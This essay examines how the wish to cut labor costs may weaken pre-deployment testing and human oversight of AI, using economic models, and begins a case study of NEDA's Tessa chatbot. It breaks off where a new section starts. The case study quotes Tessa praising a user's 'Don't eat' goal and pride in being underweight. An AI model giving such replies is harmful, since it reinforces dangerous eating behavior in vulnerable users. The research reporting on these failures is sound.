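# How the Wish to Save on Labor Affects the Safety Bar for Deployed AI

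## What the labor-cost motive and the safety bar are

Organizations often use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to employ fewer people. An insurer might let a chatbot answer its customers, or a clinic might let software decide which patients a nurse sees first. While the organization tests the system, it still pays the staff it hopes to do without, and keeping anyone on afterward to check the system's work reduces the saving. Such organizations might well launch systems on weaker evidence than they would otherwise accept, and monitor them less closely once they are running. Whether they do so in practice is an open question.

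The labor-cost motive is the aim of spending less on staff by having a system do their work. An employer can do this without layoffs by leaving posts empty when people retire, which saves the same wages, attracts less attention, and seems to be more common. In the New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), a survey of firms in New York and northern New Jersey, 4 percent of the service firms that used AI had laid off workers because of it in the previous six months. About 15 percent had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have, and just over a third had retrained staff.

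An AI system can substitute for workers by doing a task in their place, or assist them by helping them do it. The line between the two is blurry, since a drafting tool that lets three people do the work of five assists three and substitutes for two. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked 734 finance executives which roles AI would replace. Half answered that it would replace none, and 44 percent described some replacement. In office and administrative support, which includes customer service representatives, mentions of replacement outnumbered mentions of enhancement by about two to one. The distinction matters for safety because workers who use a system know the job and see its output as they work, whereas an organization that replaces them has to pay someone specifically to check that output.

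The deployer is the organization that uses a system to serve its customers, patients or users. The vendor is the company that builds or runs the system for the deployer. The European Union's AI Act makes nearly the same distinction. Its definitions, on the European Commission's page *Article 3*, describe a deployer as a body using an AI system under its own authority and a "provider" as the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. One company can be both deployer and vendor. When they are separate, the deployer saves the wages, while the vendor usually knows more about the system's faults. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that AI developers know how their models performed in internal tests and leave much of that information undisclosed.

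### The two parts of the safety bar

The safety bar is the evidence an organization requires before it deploys a system, together with the oversight it keeps afterward. It describes what the organization decides to require, not whether harm follows, because a barely tested system may do no harm and a year of testing may still miss a serious fault. The appropriate bar also depends on the system's use, since a tool that sorts office email needs less evidence behind it than one that talks to suicidal callers. The claim that the labor-cost motive lowers the bar therefore means that the same organization, with the same system and the same people at risk, would have required more evidence or oversight if it had had no wages to save.

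Pre-deployment evaluation, the part of the bar that comes before launch, means testing a system before people depend on it, in the form and setting in which they will use it. Form and setting matter because vendors commonly report scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, and those scores can miss what happens in use. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models adjusted to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, although their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. A deployer that makes a chatbot friendlier after testing it has therefore not tested the version people will use.

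Some faults appear only in real use, however careful the testing, and this is a reasonable argument for launching early. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarizes a study in which the economist Joshua Gans argues that slowing down makes little sense when only deployment can reveal the harm, provided that the deployer can reverse the rollout. Reversing it requires a fallback, meaning staff and procedures that can take the work back if the system fails. The wish to save on wages conflicts directly with keeping a fallback, because it often consists of the people whose wages the deployer wants to stop paying.

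A fallback can also weaken while the staff are still there. In a clinical study that Bengio and colleagues cite, clinicians' ability to detect tumors without AI was about 6 percent lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) also describes the loss of tacit knowledge, the practical and often unwritten understanding that people gain by doing the work. A deployer that dismisses its experienced staff and later hires the same number of newcomers has not restored its fallback.

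After launch, the bar consists of human oversight by people with the time, knowledge and authority to notice and correct a system's errors. Under *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, people overseeing high-risk systems must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. Under Recital 73, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, they should also have "the necessary competence, training and authority". They need enough time as well, because even a well-trained reviewer who has to approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has only 72 seconds for each.

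A nominal review is a human check that exists on paper but leaves the reviewer too little time or information to catch errors. A writer who has worked on an emergency helpline for children warns in *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* that oversight can become a "rubber-stamp" if its designers ignore how people behave around automated advice. In a randomized experiment that supports this worry, reported by Bengio and colleagues, 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labeling task and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. Little was at stake in that task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a hospital, but the direction probably does wherever a deployer rewards its reviewers for speed.

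### Other motives that produce the same hurry

A rushed launch is not by itself evidence of a labor-cost motive. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) describes cost-driven automation as moving the remaining people toward handling exceptions, validation and supervision. It separates this from automation that a newly capable system makes possible and from automation that takes people out of dangerous work. Only cost-driven automation matches the labor-cost motive, and even there a few other pressures are easy to mistake for it.

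Competition between AI developers is probably the most discussed pressure on the safety bar. A developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival, as Bengio and colleagues explain. This pressure acts on the vendor and would exist even if no jobs were at stake. Deployers also compete with each other. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* describes firms under peer pressure to automate and reduce headcount before their competitors gain an advantage. Those firms are trying both to keep up with competitors and to save on labor, and I would not expect anyone outside the firm to be able to separate the two motives fully.

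An outsider has little hope of pulling them fully apart.

Automating because of a worker shortage can look like automating to save on wages, but different people bear the delay when testing takes longer. An employer that cannot fill its posts has no wages to save by automating them, and another month of testing hurts the people waiting for the service. One way to distinguish the two motives is to ask whether the employer would hire if suitable candidates appeared tomorrow. The answer can be awkward, since a "shortage" sometimes means that too few people will accept the pay on offer.

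Insurers and welfare agencies may also want to pay out less in claims or benefits, which is a separate motive from saving on labor. If a new system decided every claim exactly as the staff had, an insurer could save on labor but not on payouts. A deployer that wants to pay out less also profits from wrongful refusals. One that wants only to save on labor has no reason to prefer wrongful refusals to wrongful approvals, but finding either kind of error cuts into its savings.

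Most organizations have mixed motives for investing in AI, and executives seldom put saving on labor first. In *Internet Appendix to “Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce”*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) had finance executives rate their reasons for investing in AI from 0 to 4. Reducing labor costs averaged 2.0, which was a "moderate" motivation but near the bottom of the list, while production efficiency averaged 2.9. Labor productivity averaged 2.7, and raising output per worker can also be a way to save on labor.

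### What one would expect to see

If the labor-cost motive lowers the bar, the order of events and the deployer's own documents should show some of the following:

- Managers fix the date of the staff cuts before they have the test results. Once the notices have gone out, a bad result is expensive to act on.
- The tests cover a different system or task from the one deployed, such as an earlier version, or the easy half of the questions that customers ask.
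- The deployer measures success by cost or by volume handled and keeps no comparable count of errors.
- Managers set aside warnings from the staff who do the work. Those staff have jobs to protect, so a warning proves little by itself, but a deployer that cares about the answer can check it.
- There is no fallback.

A badly run organization could show all five with any software project, whether or not it was cutting jobs. It would count against the idea if deployers with large savings at stake tested as hard as those with little to gain. It would also count against the idea if poor testing were just as common where no jobs were being cut, because haste, inexperience or competition would then explain it better. Economists' formal models allow for either outcome, depending largely on how much of the damage from a failure the deployer has to pay for.

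### Why cases alone cannot settle it

Most of what outsiders know about failed deployments comes from news reports, and reporters have little reason to cover a system that works. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, has the same bias. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that the media favor surprising or controversial incidents and that only a very small fraction of those reach the database. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, adds that such databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Slow harms are the most likely to be missed. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), writing about incidents involving children, notes that an incident-based method favors events that are acute, legally visible and alarming. A chatbot that gives thousands of people slightly worse advice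 than a clerk would have given may never appear in the database.

Counting more incidents does not fix this. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count combines how readily people report incidents, how much the systems are used and how much harm each use causes. They searched the database for conversations in which AI systems encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two matching incidents for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Because one entry can represent many cases, their estimate of the harms behind those entries rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Converting either series into a rate would require an estimate of how many such conversations took place.

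*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends getting those denominators from deployers' own audit data and from logs of near misses, or failures caught in time. It also gives a way to test whether a hidden factor could explain a difference in harm rates. If one group of deployments has RR times the harm rate of another, a hidden factor could explain the whole difference only if it multiplied both the chance of being in that group and the chance of harm by at least RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)). If deployments tied to job cuts did harm at twice the rate of others, for example, the threshold would be 2 + √2, or about 3.4. Poor management, which might produce both hasty cuts and careless testing, would have to make both job-cut deployments and harm at least 3.4 times as likely. Nobody can run this check on a handful of well-known failures, because they don't provide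 a harm rate.

Motives are also hard to establish, and public statements are a poor guide to them. US employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*) and attributed 28 percent of them to AI (Inland News Today, 2026, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*). Some employers may have cited AI to make themselves look better. In January, the research firm Oxford Economics told clients and the press that it suspected companies of presenting ordinary layoffs as good news (Fortune, 2026).

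The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts* (2026) quotes Carl-Benedikt Frey of the Oxford Internet Institute, who believes that many firms announce such cuts to "impress" investors. It also quotes Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, who sees more and more boards ordering managers to automate customer service because the boards regard it as a cost center. Both can be right about different companies. A company that has boasted of savings to its shareholders has a strong reason, once its system hurts someone, to describe the launch as an improvement in service. Dates, budgets and internal test plans are better evidence of its motive than either statement.

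The fair comparison for even a well-documented failure is the service people actually had, including its errors and waiting times. In an invented example, 1,000 people call an advice line in a week. Staff reach 700 of them and give bad advice to 1 percent, so 7 people get bad advice and 300 get none. A chatbot answers all 1,000 and gives bad advice to 2 percent, or 20 people. Which service is worse depends on what happens to the 300, and a news story about the 20 will not mention them. The comparison can also mislead in the chatbot's favor, if the line reached only 700 people because its owner had already stopped replacing staff who left.

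A system can be better than the old service and still be released below the safety bar. If two more months of testing would have reduced those 20 to 5, and the owner skipped that testing to stop paying wages sooner, then the labor-cost motive lowered the bar, even if callers were better off overall.

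## Why saved wages could lower the bar, and why they might not

Once a deployer launches a system, it can stop paying for testing and for the staff the system replaces, but launching earlier makes it more likely that a serious fault reaches users. How early a cost-conscious deployer launches depends on how much it would save in wages and how much of the damage it would have to pay for.

### What another month of testing costs

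Suppose that an untested system contains a serious fault with probability p0. Testing gradually finds and removes such faults, so that after m months the probability that one remains is p0·e^(−km). Here e is the mathematical constant of about 2.718, and k measures how quickly testing works. A fault that survives until launch costs the deployer L in compensation, lost business and repairs. Each month of testing costs c for the tests themselves, plus s in wages that the deployer could have stopped paying. That second amount is the cost of delay. The deployer's total expected cost is

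p0·e^(−km)·L + (s + c)·m

Another month is worth having only while it removes more expected loss than it costs, so the deployer stops when

k·p0·e^(−km)·L = s + c

The left side is the expected loss that testing removes per month, which shrinks as testing goes on. Solving for m gives m = (1/k)·ln(k·p0·L/(s + c)), where ln is the natural logarithm.

The numbers in this example are invented. Let p0 be 0.5 and k be 0.5 a month, so that each month of testing removes about 39 percent of the remaining risk. Testing costs $50,000 a month. The system would replace 80 people who each cost $5,000 a month, so s is $400,000 a month, and a fault would cost the deployer $4 million. The deployer would test for about 1.6 months, compared with about 6.0 months if there were no wages to save.

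The fault might also hurt people who never receive compensation. This external harm is the damage to others that the deployer doesn't pay for. If the total damage were $20 million and the deployer had to pay all of it, the deployer would test for about 4.8 months.

| Wages saved per month | Damage the deployer pays for | Months of testing | Chance that a fault remains at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
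| None | $4 million | 6.0 | 2.5% |
| $400,000 | $4 million | 1.6 | 22.5% |
| $400,000 | $20 million | 4.8 | 4.5% |
| None | $20 million | 9.2 | 0.5% |

The saved wages are a real benefit, since the money can lower prices or pay for another service. Even a deployer that paid for all the harm would cut its testing from 9.2 months to 4.8 to get the savings sooner. Testing for only 1.6 months is too short compared with 4.8, and that gap exists because $16 million of the damage falls on someone else. It would therefore be a mistake to treat 6.0 months as the right answer and blame the saved wages for the whole drop to 1.6. One objection is that the 80 people lose what the deployer gains. If they stay unemployed for a long time, the benefit to society is less than $400,000 a month, and the right amount of testing is between 4.8 and 9.2 months.

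The gap is 3.2 months whether or not there are wages to save, because its length depends only on k and on how the total damage compares with the deployer's share. But the savings make the gap more expensive for society. A deployer with no wages to save stops 3.2 months too soon when little risk is left, which costs society about $240,000 on average. A deployer with $400,000 a month at stake stops while the risk is still high, and the same gap costs about $2.15 million. In this model, the wish to save on labor therefore causes most of its harm where deployers already avoid paying for much of the damage.

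Small changes in the deployer's beliefs also greatly affect how long it tests. If the vendor persuades the deployer that the chance of a serious fault is 25 percent rather than 50, the deployer tests for 0.2 months. If the savings reach $950,000 a month, it does not test.

Software engineers have used this kind of stopping rule for decades. Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, trace it to a 1980 paper by Okumoto and Goel. The formula in that paper has the same form but uses an expected number of faults instead of a single fault, and each fault costs more to fix after release than before. Koch and Kubat added a penalty for late release in 1983.

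Nagaraju and Fiondella also tried the rule on a published record of 397 software faults, using illustrative prices and updating the rule's estimates as the faults came in. Following the rule would first have meant releasing the software after 30,500 units of testing time, but the cheapest time to release turned out to be 79,397 units. Releasing at the earlier point would have cost about 21 percent more than the minimum, and waiting another 20 updates would have cut the excess to about 5 percent. This is only one dataset, but it suggests that a manager who stops testing as soon as the rule allows may well stop too early.

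### Two ways around the trade-off

A deployer in a hurry can test faster instead of testing less. Suppose the deployer in the example triples its testing budget to $150,000 a month, and this doubles k to 1. It now tests for 1.3 months, less than before, yet the chance of a remaining fault drops from 22.5 percent to about 14 percent. Its expected cost also falls by roughly $360,000. A deployer with no wages to save would lose money by making the same change, because slower testing doesn't cost it any savings. So a large saving can pay for a bigger test team, and the number of months spent on testing is a poor measure of the safety bar.

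The formula also assumes that nobody can repair a fault after launch. In practice, a vendor can often correct a system for all its users at once, which makes an early launch cheaper. In the model in *Sell First, Fix Later*, the larger the market, the more a software company gains by releasing a product with more bugs and investing in repairs afterward. But a monopolist in the same model releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, so an early release isn't always careless.

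Making the vendor pay for more of the defects also doesn't necessarily delay the launch. *Patching the Cloud* compares companies that sell software for customers to run themselves with companies that run it for them, as most AI vendors do. The company that runs the software bears more of the cost of defects, yet in the paper's model it releases earlier, with more defects, and still earns a higher profit. Perhaps the higher profit makes each month of waiting more expensive. But both papers are about software that can be corrected after release, and a patch that stops a chatbot from giving dangerous advice doesn't help anyone who has already followed it.

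### Quality that a contract leaves out

A client could try to close the gap by requiring the testing in its contract with the provider. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, explain why this often fails. They compared a government that runs a service itself, such as a prison, with one that hires a private company to do it. The provider can put effort e into cutting costs, which saves c(e) dollars but lowers the quality of the service by an amount worth b(e) dollars. (This c is unrelated to the testing cost above.) The two sides cannot write b(e) into the contract, because they cannot foresee every way of cutting costs and a court could not measure the quality lost.

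One unit of effort costs one dollar. The private provider keeps whatever it saves, so it goes on cutting until the last unit of effort saves exactly one dollar:

c′(e) = 1

The mark ′ means the effect of one more unit of effort. The best point for society also counts the quality that the last unit destroys:

c′(e) − b′(e) = 1

Since each further unit of effort saves less than the one before, the provider passes the second point before reaching the first. Suppose, in units of $100,000, that c(e) = 4√e and b(e) = e. The provider stops at e = 4, having saved $800,000 but spent $400,000 on effort and caused $400,000 in lost quality, so society gains nothing. Had it stopped at e = 1, it would have saved $400,000 for $100,000 in effort and $100,000 in lost quality, a net gain of $200,000.

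Hart and colleagues do not argue against saving money. They assume that extra effort to cut costs never reduces the value of quality by more than it saves, and they find that government employees cut costs too little because they need approval for each change and keep at most half of the gain. A private provider also has at least as much reason as a government employee to improve quality, if it can negotiate a higher price for the improvement. Costs are therefore always lower under private provision, while quality may be higher or lower.

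Much of this applies to AI, with the deployer in the provider's place. A city can require a helpline to answer within ten seconds, day and night, and easily check that it does. It is much harder to write a contract that limits how often the helpline gives harmful answers to questions nobody anticipated. Unless the contract mentions staffing, the provider may be free to replace its trained staff with a chatbot and keep the savings.

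The prison cases in the paper also concern saving on labor. Private prisons in the United States were perhaps 10 percent cheaper, roughly because they spent less on guards. ESMOR, a company that ran an immigration detention center in New Jersey, won its contract partly by planning to pay lower wages. The contract specified the types of workers ESMOR should hire, but the company still hired people who had guarded goods in warehouses, and it broke the training terms outright. When a riot started in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. However, a survey of three women's prisons in New Mexico found that the private one had better quality.

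Stockholm's ambulances provide a cleaner test, because chance largely decides whether a patient gets a public or a private one. Knutsson and Tyrefors (2022), in *The Quality and Efficiency Between Public and Private Firms*, found that the private ambulances cost less and did better on response time, which their contracts covered. But their patients had a 1.4 percent higher risk of dying within three years, an outcome the contracts left out. The evidence suggested that the companies had saved money on the quality of their crews. The study did not involve AI, but a deployer that reports how fast its chatbot replies and doesn't count its wrong answers could easily produce the same pattern.

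The problem is smaller when the client can measure what it wants. Hart and colleagues favor private suppliers for weapons, partly because a government can write performance requirements into the contract and test against them. A good pre-deployment evaluation could serve the same purpose for an AI system, at least for the faults it covers. Competition can also solve the problem if customers can judge quality and go elsewhere, since the provider loses money when quality falls. Hart and colleagues thought customers could plausibly do this for schools but probably not for health care.

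### How much of the damage the deployer pays for

A chatbot's mistake can cost very little. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy did not allow this, and Air Canada refused the refund. It argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information and that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct rule.

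In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected both arguments and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages, interest and fees.

The case doesn't show whether Air Canada used the chatbot to save on labor, because the airline didn't tell the Civil Resolution Tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, let alone whether it had replaced anyone. It does give an idea of what an error costs. A deployer saving 400,000 dollars a month, in the same currency, would have to lose about 490 such cases a month to cancel out its savings. The sum awarded was fair to Moffatt, who got back the money lost on the fares. The external harm in a case like this comes from customers who receive the same wrong answer and never claim, and probably few people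 would pursue an airline for 15 months over a few hundred dollars.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put the deployer's share of the damage at the center of a model of spending on checks. A firm in their model decides how many AI agents to deploy and how much to spend on verifying their work. It keeps adding to the verification budget until the last dollar spares it just one dollar of damage that it would otherwise have had to pay for. How much a dollar spares the firm depends on several things:

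- the share of the damage that the firm pays for, whether through lawsuits, insurance requirements or lost reputation
- the amount of work the agents do
- how often unchecked work departs from what people wanted
- how much additional work a dollar of checking can cover

In the model by Catalini and colleagues, firms spend more on checks when they face more liability or deploy more agents, and less when the agents are more reliable. If the firm's share of the damage falls to nearly zero, its spending on checks falls to the lowest feasible level, however much damage the agents do. Catalini and colleagues do not test these results against the budgets of real firms.

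Full replacement can lead a company to test more, because automating an entire call center exposes it to far more claims than automating a tenth of the calls. But a larger deployment also saves more wages, so each month of delay costs more, which weakens this effect. With the illustrative numbers from before, the full-size deployment gets 1.6 months of testing. One a tenth the size, with a tenth of the savings and a tenth of the possible loss, gets only 0.2 months, because the tests still cost $50,000 a month. One ten times larger gets 1.8 months, which is almost the most that increasing scale alone can produce. Full replacement increases testing more if it makes a failure disproportionately worse, for example because no staff remain to take over. If that doubled the deployer's loss to $8 million, the deployer would test for 3.0 months.

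Checking also requires labor, and the deployer may want to save on that too. Catalini and colleagues note that expert audits of AI cost more as experts' wages rise, which gives companies a reason to drop the audit in the high-stakes work that needs an expert. They also warn against having one AI system check another as a cheap replacement, since similar systems tend to make the same mistakes.

Even a deployer that pays for reviewers may have trouble keeping them attentive. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) describes a reviewer who can catch an AI system's wrong answers by making an effort. If the system is wrong 10 percent of the time, that effort can change the result in only one case out of ten. At 1 percent, it can do so in only one case out of a hundred. An employer that pays only for correct final answers would therefore need to offer a bonus about ten times as large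 to get the same effort.

The cost of careful review grows without limit as the system approaches perfection. Better payment rules can reduce that cost, and a more accurate system also makes fewer errors for reviewers to catch. But a deployer that keeps the old pay scheme after the system improves will probably end up with review in name only.

### Competition, reputation and insurance

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that competition generally makes deployers invest more in safety than would maximize their industry's profit. In the model, one vendor supplies several competing deployers, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. Accidents cost a deployer money through penalties and lost reputation, so safety spending lowers its cost per sale. A deployer with lower costs sells more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. Because it ignores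 its rivals' losses when deciding how much to spend on safety, it spends more than would be most profitable for the industry as a whole.

The effect can be fairly large. Suppose five deployers offer moderately similar services (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), and doubling the amount of safety training data halves the avoidable cost of accidents. Where the deployers' own spending sets the level of safety, Tsoy's formulas give a level about 1.5 times the one that would maximize industry profit. But adding rivals also reduces each deployer's profits, which can lower total safety investment.

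The vendor, on the other hand, may invest too little in safety. Its safety work benefits every deployer that uses the model, but it negotiates its fee with each of them separately and recovers only part of that benefit. The deployers might be willing to pay for more safety if they acted together, but separate negotiations give them no way to do so. A deployer that relies on its vendor's testing could therefore be relying on the party that underinvests in safety.

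This is a good reason not to assume that competition among deployers lowers the bar, but it isn't conclusive. Industry profit is a low standard, and a deployer can exceed it and still do too little for the people its system might hurt. Tsoy leaves catastrophic risks out of the model and direct harm to consumers out of the main measure of welfare. When an appendix includes that harm, the best level of investment does not necessarily rise. More importantly, Tsoy's deployers buy safety as training data and never have to postpone a launch to get it. A real deployer could pay generously for that data and still cut its final tests short so it can stop paying wages sooner.

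Both Tsoy and Catalini et al. count damage to reputation among the deployer's losses from a failure. In the worked example, a deployer that expected to lose another $16 million in business after a serious failure would test for the full 4.8 months without any outside pressure. The threat of lost business has this effect only if customers find out about the failure and can go elsewhere. Airline passengers often can switch, but someone calling a crisis line at night, or a patient whose insurer allows only one clinic, usually can't.

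Insurance encourages the deployer to test before launch if the insurer charges less for a well-tested system, but it removes the reason to test if the premium is the same regardless. With a policy that covers everything above the first $500,000, the deployer in the example would launch immediately, because testing is worth its cost only if the deployer's own loss would exceed $1.8 million. An insurer that covers only what the deployer legally owes has no more reason than the deployer to worry about the other $16 million.

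*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) makes a separate argument that competition leads firms to automate too much. In its model, dismissed workers spend less, which reduces sales for every firm in the sector. A firm that automates keeps the whole saving but, if there are ten similar firms, bears only a tenth of the lost sales. With one set of illustrative numbers, firms in a highly competitive market automate twice as much as would be best for their joint profits. The mechanism resembles external harm but involves lost demand rather than safety. The basic model assumes that a task produces the same output whether a person or a machine does it, so it cannot show whether firms test their systems properly.

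### The value of keeping the staff for a while

Dismissing experienced staff is hard to undo, and economists have long argued that such choices deserve extra caution. *Metis AI* (2026) summarizes two versions of this argument. Arrow and Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and its results are uncertain, being able to change course later has a value of its own. Dixit and Pindyck compared making an irreversible commitment to using up a financial option, which means a firm should require more than a small expected profit before it commits.

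*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) applies this to companies deciding whether to install an AI system now, run a pilot or wait. Suppose, for example, that installing a system next year would cost $1 million, and the system is equally likely to turn out to be worth $1.2 million or $0.8 million. A company that waits will install it only in the good case, so waiting is worth half of $200,000, or $100,000. If the possible values are instead $1.6 million and $0.4 million, the average is the same but waiting is worth $300,000. Greater uncertainty therefore raises the value of waiting, and of a pilot, without making immediate installation more attractive.

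Tewari, who is an investor, also finds that faster progress in AI can be a reason to delay full deployment. A company that commits today may be unable to benefit from next year's better models without paying for a new installation, while a pilot lets it learn in the meantime at limited cost. But in Tewari's model, a company that waits still gives up what the system would earn or save now, so the larger the immediate wage savings, the more it loses by waiting.

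By the same reasoning, a deployer can have some selfish reason to keep a fallback after launch. The deployer that stopped testing after 1.6 months faced a 22.5 percent chance that a serious fault remained. Suppose that any such fault would show up within three months and that the old staff could take over and prevent three-quarters of the damage. Keeping all 80 people for those months would cost $1.2 million but reduce the deployer's own expected loss by only $675,000, so it lets them go. When the full $20 million in damage is counted, keeping them would prevent about $3.4 million in expected damage, which makes them well worth keeping. If a third of them could do the job almost as well, they would cost $400,000, and the deployer would gain by keeping them even if it cared only about its own costs.

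Some deployers may find it cheapest to keep staff permanently. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) treats automation as a matter of degree, with a cost that depends on the accuracy a task requires. If the last few percentage points of accuracy are very expensive to get from a system, leaving the difficult cases to staff can be cheaper.

Similarly, *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) adds the risks of unreliability, broken rules and lost reputation to the price of using AI. Once a firm includes these risks, a system that seemed cheaper than an employee can cost more. But the model takes the size of the risks as given instead of deriving it from liability or insurance. A firm that expects never to pay for its failures can therefore enter a figure close to zero, which makes the system seem cheaper than the employee again.

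## The eating disorders helpline that closed in favor of a chatbot

In March 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), the largest US nonprofit in its field, told its helpline staff that it would close the helpline and move to a chatbot named Tessa. Researchers had tested Tessa in a randomized trial, but by 2023 the version on NEDA's website could compose its own answers, some of which were dieting tips. NEDA took the chatbot offline on May 30, two days before the staff were due to lose their jobs.

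### An overloaded helpline and a union vote

Nearly 70,000 people used the helpline in 2022, by phone, text or online chat. WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*, a report by the broadcaster NPR, says that contacts more than doubled after the pandemic began, and that more of the people seeking help were suicidal or described abuse. The helpline could not respond immediately to 46 percent of first contacts, and a reply to a message could take 6 to 11 days. The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023) puts the longest wait at seven days, citing NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson.

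Very few of the helpline's workers were paid, though sources disagree on the numbers. NEDA told NPR that the helpline had five or six paid staff, two supervisors and between 90 and 165 volunteers at any given time. Vice's *Eating Disorder Helpline Fires Staff, Transitions to Chatbot After Unionization* gives six paid staff and up to 200 volunteers, citing Abbie Harper, a paid associate. Harper explains in Labor Notes' *A Union Busting Chatbot?* (2023) that the associates trained and supervised the volunteers and took over conversations in emergencies. In 2022 the associates asked managers for adequate staffing, continuing training and chances of promotion. When their requests failed, they formed a union.

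Accounts also differ on how soon the layoff notice followed the union vote. Labor Notes reports that it came two weeks after the vote, while Vice reports that it came four days after the workers unionized. Both fit the docket of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that runs union elections. *National Eating Disorders Association* (2023) lists a count on March 17, with four votes for the union, none against and one void ballot, and a certification on March 27.

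On March 31, in a call that NPR later obtained, NEDA's board chair told the staff that the helpline would wind down, with "a transition to Tessa, the AI-assisted technology, expected around June 1." An email to volunteers the same day also announced the move to the chatbot. NEDA later denied that Tessa was a replacement. In VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (2023), Thompson blames "conflated reporting" for the idea that it was, and says that a chatbot cannot replace human interaction. But NEDA had itself announced the helpline's closure and the transition to Tessa together, and its staff could hardly have understood the call to mean anything other than a replacement.

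### What the researchers had tested

Tessa was meant to save labor from the beginning. It grew out of Student Bodies, an online course for women at risk of eating disorders, which worked better when a human moderator encouraged the participants. According to the medical news site MDedge, moderators spent more than 45 minutes with participants, and the researchers doubted that anyone would offer the course widely if it took that much of moderators' time. With funding from NEDA, a team that included researchers at Stanford and Washington University had a chatbot take over part of the moderators' job. The team wanted to do without paid moderators, but it also tested the chatbot carefully.

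The chatbot, Tessa, led users through an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as exercise, bingeing and the ideal of thinness, and answered them with prewritten replies. It contained some AI, an algorithm that judged whether a user's comment was positive or negative and chose the reply accordingly. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* therefore disputes that Tessa was ever truly rule-based. But the researchers had written the course and could check and rewrite its replies.

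The trial, *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021), enrolled 700 women at high risk. The researchers randomly assigned 352 to the chatbot and 348 to a waiting list and followed both groups for six months. Concern about weight and body shape fell more in the chatbot group, with a difference of 0.20 standard deviations at three months and 0.19 at six. This effect is small, and means that the average woman with the chatbot did better than roughly 58 percent of the women on the waiting list.

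Overall symptoms of eating disorders also fell further in the chatbot group at three months, by 0.29 standard deviations, but the groups did not differ significantly at six. The chatbot made no difference to depression, anxiety or belief in the thin ideal. Most encouragingly, the odds of remaining free of a clinical eating disorder were 2.37 times as high with the chatbot at three months and 2.13 times as high at six. For example, if 80 percent of the waiting-list group had stayed well at six months, about 90 percent of the chatbot group would have.

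Evelyn Attia, a psychiatrist at Columbia University who sat on NEDA's board, told MDedge that the study's structure was "very preliminary." The trial compared Tessa with a waiting list, which shows whether the chatbot is better than nothing, and Attia wanted to see it compared with another kind of help. In 2023, NEDA would have needed a comparison with a helpline volunteer, which the trial did not include.

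The team had also looked for harmful replies by reviewing up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users, together with the chatbot's answers (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022, *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*). Tessa praised users by default, sometimes after a harmful statement. When it asked for a small healthy eating goal, one user typed "Don't eat," and Tessa told the user to "pat yourself on the back." Another user said they had felt best when underweight, with visible bones, and Tessa called it "awesome" that the user could recognize such a moment.

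The researchers replaced most of the praise with neutral wording, but the new reply to "Don't eat" thanked the user for thinking about the question and still ignored the plan to stop eating. Repairs and additions could also cause new faults. After the team sent a system-wide reminder in January 2020, some users could no longer stop the messages.

Chan and colleagues therefore recommended that someone keep reading the transcripts even after a program is finished, because any later change can introduce new problems. Their own reading took at most 60 hours over six months, plus eight one-hour meetings and the time spent on repairs. A small charity could probably manage this kind of human oversight.

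The researchers used a survey to screen out people who already appeared to have an eating disorder, and referred them to NEDA's helpline and its list of treatment providers. The helpline that NEDA decided to close was therefore part of the safety arrangements for the study that tested Tessa.

### What was running on the website

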